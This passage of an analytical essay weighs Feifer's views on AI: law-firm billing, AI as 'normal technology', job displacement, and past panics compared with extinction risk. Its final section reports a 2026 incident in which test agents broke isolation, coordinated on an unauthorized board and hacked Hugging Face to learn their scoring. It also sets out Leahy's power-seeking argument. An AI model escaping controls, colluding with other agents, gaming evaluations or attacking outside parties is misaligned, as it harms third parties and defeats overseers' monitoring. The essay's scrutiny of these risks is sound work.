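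Investors are making much the same bet as Feifer. Crosby, a law firm that uses AI to review contracts, charges by the document, according to *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, a page from Sequoia Capital, one of its backers. Dong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported in October that Crosby had raised more than $80 million and was valued at $400 million, less than two years after its founding. That month it bid for the name and internal data of Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a famous Wall Street firm that was closing. Weil was still profitable and collapsed because its partners were leaving, so its closure doesn't fit neatly into Feifer's story. Crosby's valuation also reflects what investors hope it will earn, so it doesn't show whether they and Feifer are right. PYMNTS's *AI Law Firm Crosby Bids for Weil Gotshal’s Name and Data* (2026) reports that Kirkland & Ellis,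 an older firm, has committed $500 million to its own AI platform.

Nobody can say which firm was first, so it would be hard to name a winner in any case. The ABA Journal cites a 2023 survey in which firms already used alternative fees for nearly a quarter of their work, though some of these were blended rates, which are still hourly. Law firms might also miss out on the windfall. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) says that companies' legal departments are using AI to spend less on outside lawyers. Three years on, Feifer's bet looks premature at best. Above the Law (2026) points out that somebody predicts the end of the billable hour every few years, and that firms then raise their hourly rates.

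### Dull uses and the microwave

Feifer draws a general rule from the lawyers: "Don't start with the technology." He tells business owners to list what isn't working before asking whether AI could help. The rule is sensible whatever happens to law firms, but their experience suggests also asking for whom something isn't working, since hourly billing has annoyed clients for decades while making partners rich.

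He had given similar advice on DataFramed in 2023, telling companies to start with the purpose of the business and to prefer dull uses of AI. His example, from the property management software company AppFolio, was a notice about an elevator. A building manager has to write many such messages and gains little from writing them well. The stakes are also low because the manager can check a short notice at a glance.

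By the time of the Paychex interview, Feifer had a slogan for finding these uses: "Stop doing what people hate." It came from Jesse Cole, who owns the Savannah Bananas, an exhibition baseball team. Cole nearly went bankrupt running an ordinary team, then asked himself what people disliked about baseball. They thought the game was slow and the food was expensive. Without using AI, he sped up the game, added stunts and dancing, and included unlimited food in the ticket price.

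The host, Gene Marks, gave an example that did involve AI. A company that sells windows and doors spent $10,000 on an app that listens to a salesperson talking with a customer and drafts a price quote. The salespeople used to complain about the paperwork and often got it wrong. Now they only have to approve the draft. Feifer liked that they had been complaining, because it meant the company already knew where to look. But people also hate some chores that protect them. If the salespeople come to find approving the quotes tedious, the company would be unwise to drop that step.

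Feifer doesn't think owners need to hurry. Many of them are too busy to rethink how they work, and he sees AI as "normal technology" that will spread about as unevenly as other tools have. He told Marks that the founder of a company called Fetch didn't understand why employees were slow to take up AI until they explained that they were busy with their jobs. The founder suspended their regular work for four days so that they could experiment, and Feifer says the results were transformative. A shop with three employees would find it harder to spare the time. Feifer himself asks AI for twenty possible headlines or a quote for a press release, but doesn't write his main work with it.

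Both interviews come from companies with something to sell: DataCamp sells courses in data and AI, and Paychex sells payroll and human-resources services. Feifer is a Paychex customer, and Marks writes for *Entrepreneur*'s website, so a hostile interview was unlikely. Feifer also makes money by telling audiences that they can cope with change. Even so, he was less enthusiastic about AI than he might have been. When Marks asked what business he would start with $10 million, Feifer said he would look for an opportunity in people's reaction to AI instead of joining the rush to invest in it. He recalled that Redfin set out to remove agents from home sales but ended up hiring many, because buyers wanted a person they trusted.

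On DataFramed, Feifer said that he was not a technologist and declined to predict what AI would become. When Marks asked about the privacy of business data, he said that other people specialize in that. He added that he doesn't worry about his own data because he hasn't seen a clear case of a model revealing one company's secrets to another, and because his information is a grain of sand among everything the models have taken in. That reasoning may be good enough for a magazine editor's headlines, but lawyers and accountants have promised to keep clients' information confidential and can't waive that promise on their behalf.

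Feifer's favorite comparison for AI is the microwave oven, which lets him give advice without making predictions. He says that almost everybody has a microwave and that it is astonishing technology, but nobody cooks every meal in it. After decades of trial and error, people know that it reheats pizza well, ruins steak and makes eggs explode. With AI, he says, people are still "putting everything in the microwave" and will find out what belongs there. When the HR staff of a global financial company asked him whether AI would replace them, he said that some startup had surely built a tool to do that, but that this didn't mean anyone would want it.

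The microwave comparison is a good argument against buying something just because a competitor has. It is less useful for predicting what AI will eventually be good for. A microwave's abilities don't change, so someone who learns that it cooks steak badly has no reason to try again. AI models improve from one version to the next, so a business that rules out AI for a task after one failed trial may be wrong within a year.

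## Where Feifer's views on AI are disputed

The microwave comparison assumes that AI, like a microwave, is a tool whose limits people learn by trying it. Feifer thinks it is. On the podcast Beyond Unstoppable (2024), in an interview apparently recorded in 2023, he said that almost everything people experience repeats something that happened before. He added that people can tell themselves this time is different, but he doesn't believe it.

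### Is AI a normal technology?

Feifer told Paychex in 2026 that AI will "largely" follow "the rules of normal technology" and is not "a weird alien force" that will change everything about people's lives. His main evidence was how slowly small businesses adopt it. He also suspected that surveys overstate the depth of adoption because they count owners who get help with emails from ChatGPT. He had been less sure in 2023, when he said in TriNet's *Change Is Inevitable and So Is AI. Are You Ready?* that it was too early to know whether AI was the most transformative technology.

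The phrase is best known from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Feifer didn't mention. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Their argument depends on distinguishing between better models, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. A model may improve within months, but a hospital must change its procedures, training and insurance before relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large effects to take decades.

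Feifer has made part of the case for caution himself. He told TriNet that the fields with the most to gain from AI, such as law, should also be the most cautious, because people's lives and businesses are at stake, and that financial services are regulated for a reason. But on Beyond Unstoppable he asked why anyone should trust the "300-year-old men" in Congress to regulate AI, and he warned that an American pause would let China decide what AI does. The only rule he proposed was that anything AI produces be labeled. Narayanan is more open to limits. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, he thinks AI could be liberating if society sets the right guardrails on its training and use. Cars and electricity became normal partly because governments made safety rules for them, so comparing AI with earlier technologies supports regulating it at least as much as leaving it alone.

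The adoption figures do look normal. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, and that use at work is rising gradually. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in mid-2026 that the normal view fits much of the evidence. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose work had recently seemed easy to automate.

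The models themselves have improved much faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks.

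These two sets of figures are compatible, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to improve faster than businesses adopt them. Both measures also have weaknesses. A count of businesses using AI gives a firm that occasionally drafts an email with it the same weight as one whose agents write most of its software. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which much office work lacks, and is based on a 50% success rate, which would be too low for work such as bookkeeping.

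Feifer says AI adoption is slow because people are busy, but it may not stay slow once models can do more of the adopting themselves. Busyness is a serious obstacle to a tool that an owner must learn, set up and supervise, but a much smaller one to an agent that can set itself up and then do three days' work. When Ben Angel, the host of Beyond Unstoppable, asked whether AI was moving faster than the Industrial Revolution, Feifer agreed that it was but said that speed is relative. He argued that to people who had only ever heard live music, the phonograph was at least as radical as ChatGPT. He may be right about how change feels, but nursing degrees and lawsuits take as long as they did before ChatGPT, so a faster technology leaves people and courts with less time to adjust.

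If AI is normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, adoption should keep rising slowly over the next few years and economic growth should stay ordinary, even as the models' scores rise rapidly. A sudden increase in the work that firms give AI without checking it would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view and Feifer's.

### Will AI reduce jobs?

Feifer told Paychex about a woman on a plane who had just replaced her social media manager with AI. "I don't worry about the loss of jobs," he said. The manager had been bad at the work, and the job hadn't existed 15 years earlier. He then cited the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines take over must leave less for people.

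He had made the argument more fully to Angel, who said that AI had saved him over $100,000 in a year and that he no longer needed the editor and researcher he used to hire for his books. Feifer replied that automation shifts jobs without causing a net loss. Otherwise, he said, everyone would have been out of work since the Industrial Revolution. For example, if AI makes travel cheaper to book, more people will travel, and somebody has to serve them. He said the tractor had similarly given Americans the time and money for a leisure economy that included professional baseball. Professional baseball is older than the gasoline tractor, but the argument would work just as well with earlier farm machines.

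His favorite example is knitting. A historian told him that when machines took over making plain socks, the knitters who lost that work became more inventive and created regional styles such as Fair Isle sweaters. Feifer called the knitters' losses "real concerns" when he spoke to TriNet, and he told Angel that AI would produce "winners and losers". While he was at *Men's Health*, its publisher closed *Best Life*, a spin-off that existed to attract luxury advertisers, and laid off the staff. He says the closure disrupted their lives but was not a bad thing overall, because a magazine created for one market has no right to exist once that market is gone.

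The lump of labor fallacy is real, but Feifer relies on it too heavily. If the amount of work isn't fixed, it can shrink as well as grow. He also explains the fallacy with immigrants, who take jobs but create others by spending their wages, and says the same is true of technology. But software has no wages to spend, so automation creates new demand only if it lowers prices or somebody spends the extra profit, and the number of new jobs depends on what people buy.

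Weak AI could be worse for workers than strong AI. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, presents the economist Benjamin Jones's view that people can keep well-paid work by concentrating on the bottlenecks that automation leaves behind. Jones thinks this historical pattern would break down in one case, when AI is mediocre rather than superintelligent. For example, a chatbot that is just good enough to replace a call-center worker but saves the company little money removes a wage without making anything much cheaper, and Feifer's travel example works only if prices fall.

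Even if total employment holds up, the people who lost the old jobs may not get the new ones. Suppose AI eliminates 100 call-center jobs in Manila, and data center construction creates 100 jobs for electricians in Virginia. Anyone who predicted a net loss would be wrong, but 100 people in Manila would still be looking for work. Forecasts of net change obscure the same problem. *Don't Panic* (2026), a paper from the free-market think tank CEI that argues against an AI jobs doomsday, cites a 2023 World Economic Forum projection that automation would destroy 83 million jobs by 2027 and create 69 million. The net loss would be 14 million jobs, but far more people would have to find other work.

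In *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism*, Wright (2024) responds to Andreessen, who had pointed out that in late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Wright replies that a global total does not show how American factory workers fared, many of whom lost out to automation and outsourcing. He accepts that technology tends to make societies richer in the long run but warns that if the disruption is big enough, the long run "could take a very long time to materialize."

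History gives some reason to worry about those workers. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost jobs at struggling firms in the 1980s had long-term losses averaging 25% of their earnings a year. The new style of sweater shows that Feifer's knitters were ingenious, but not whether their incomes held up any better.

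Feifer also told TriNet about the 1940s strike in which the American musicians' union stopped its members from recording because it worried that records and radio were taking their work. He says the strike left room for outsiders and so helped rock and roll to rise, and he warns writers not to withdraw from AI in the same way. He didn't mention that the strike also got record companies to agree to pay royalties into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free concerts. Some of the musicians who lost work to recordings were therefore paid out of the proceeds.

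The number of layoffs so far supports Feifer's view. Fortune's December article reports that Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with some 160 million employed people. Goldman believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but it also estimates that data center construction employs 319,000 more people than the trend would predict. However, a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to get one of those construction jobs, and many of them will end when the buildings are finished.

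Counting layoffs also misses the people whom companies never hire. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, and RAISE US. The study found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the study, the gap comes from missing hires rather than layoffs, and AI is only a possible cause. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have been replacing workers with it, so at least the early part probably has other causes.

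Call centers provide more direct evidence. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI can't perform any job from 2022 "end-to-end", not even customer support. That is compatible with Revelio's finding, because a call center whose chatbot handles a third of the calls needs fewer workers, even if it still needs some.

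To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow individual workers for several years and compare those in jobs exposed to AI with similar people in jobs it barely affects. They would also have to include young people who never got a first job. For now, Feifer looks right that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but he has little evidence that the people it displaces recover.

### Do past panics count against existential risk?

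Feifer has said much less about human extinction than about jobs, and he does not appear to have published any argument about it. He does not discuss it in his interviews with DataFramed, TriNet or Paychex. In a July 2023 podcast interview with Feifer, Cal Fussman wondered whether people were taking "baby steps toward the end of humanity". According to Fussman's summary of the episode, Feifer calmed fears of AI by describing panicked reactions to earlier innovations, but the summary includes no answer from him about extinction. Feifer discussed past panics again in Fine Mess' *AI* (2024), in which another guest, the AI expert Meredith Broussard, explained why human control over the technology leaves less to fear.

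Angel pointed out to Feifer that AI's own creators were issuing warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, had recently resigned from Google to speak about the dangers. Feifer replied that with every technology, one creator has a change of heart and the press elevates that person above a whole industry of people working on good things. He compared the warnings to the comic-book scare and said they came from both sincere people and "hysterics who benefit from hysteria".

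Feifer explained the mixture with a story economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because they could sell alcohol illegally. In the debate about AI, his bootleggers are people who make money by scaring the public and large companies that would like regulation to crush their smaller rivals.

People who gain from a warning, like the cab drivers who sneered at umbrellas, may still be right. The comic-book comparison also fits Hinton poorly, because he was warning about his own field and gave up a job to do it, while Wertham had no part in making the comics he campaigned against. The heads of AI companies fit the bootlegger story better, though not perfectly. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development,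 with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. A slowdown might protect the leading companies from competition, but it would also hold back their own products.

In *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (April 2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticized the use of past panics to dismiss the fear of AI. He argued that a false alarm about coffee shows only that people can be wrong about danger, which nobody denies, and that an opponent can always cite an alarm that came true. Feifer's history is also mostly about other kinds of fear. People thought bicycles would drive riders insane and novels would make women infertile, but few expected either to end the human race. *On AI Doom* grants that if every generation had made a well-reasoned case that the end was near, people could reasonably disregard the latest one, but it finds that scientifically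 serious fears of extinction began only with nuclear weapons.

The fear of AI also began differently from most of Feifer's examples, in which people panicked about something they had just seen their children or neighbors using. According to Brookings, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, about AI systems that could outsmart people and that nobody might be able to control. The causes Feifer gives for panic, such as mistaking a change of form for a loss, don't easily explain a warning about machines that did not yet exist.

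A record of survival can't offer much comfort either. Feifer told Angel that society came under enormous strain during the pandemic but "all of it held", and he attributes this to the same human drive to build that brought people through every earlier disaster. But no archive could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. He also likes to say that the bubonic plague gave Europe the employment contract, since the surviving serfs could demand payment for their work, but extinction would leave no survivors to benefit.

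Feifer also argues that people waste their energy debating whether something should happen when it has already happened, and that AI "is here." That is true of ChatGPT, but most people who worry about extinction from AI are worried about more powerful systems that companies haven't built yet, and whether to build them is still an open question.

The main objection to the historical comparison is that earlier inventions, such as the phonograph, did not pursue goals. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, argued that a system can be dangerous without hating people, because more resources, energy and knowledge of its surroundings will help it achieve any goal. If it is intelligent enough, he said, it will by default disempower anyone who stands in its way.

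An incident in July 2026 gave this argument some support. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluators would score them. Nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside company, and they did so as a step toward another goal, much as Leahy's argument predicts.

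A skeptic can reply that the agents were taking a hacking test, so their hacking was unsurprising, and that learning how a test is scored is far from taking over the world. People also discovered and investigated the incident within weeks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by AI researchers, argues that any path to extinction would pass several checkpoints, which would show when the danger was becoming pressing. It also rejects the assumption that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. EFF summarizes Narayanan's position as the view that even superintelligent AI can't ruin the world "unless we let it."

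The break-in looks like a checkpoint, and checkpoints are useful only if somebody stops at them. It is also evidence against relying on human control, as Broussard did in 2024, because the agents got around controls meant to keep them apart. It doesn't show that AI could defeat a determined effort to shut it down. No experiment can safely test extinction, but developers can test whether more capable agents stay within their limits when breaking out would help them succeed, and whether monitors catch the ones that don't. Leahy's argument would be much weaker if agents became more obedient as they became more capable. But if they broke out more often and hid it better, the history of bicycles and radio would not rebut his argument.
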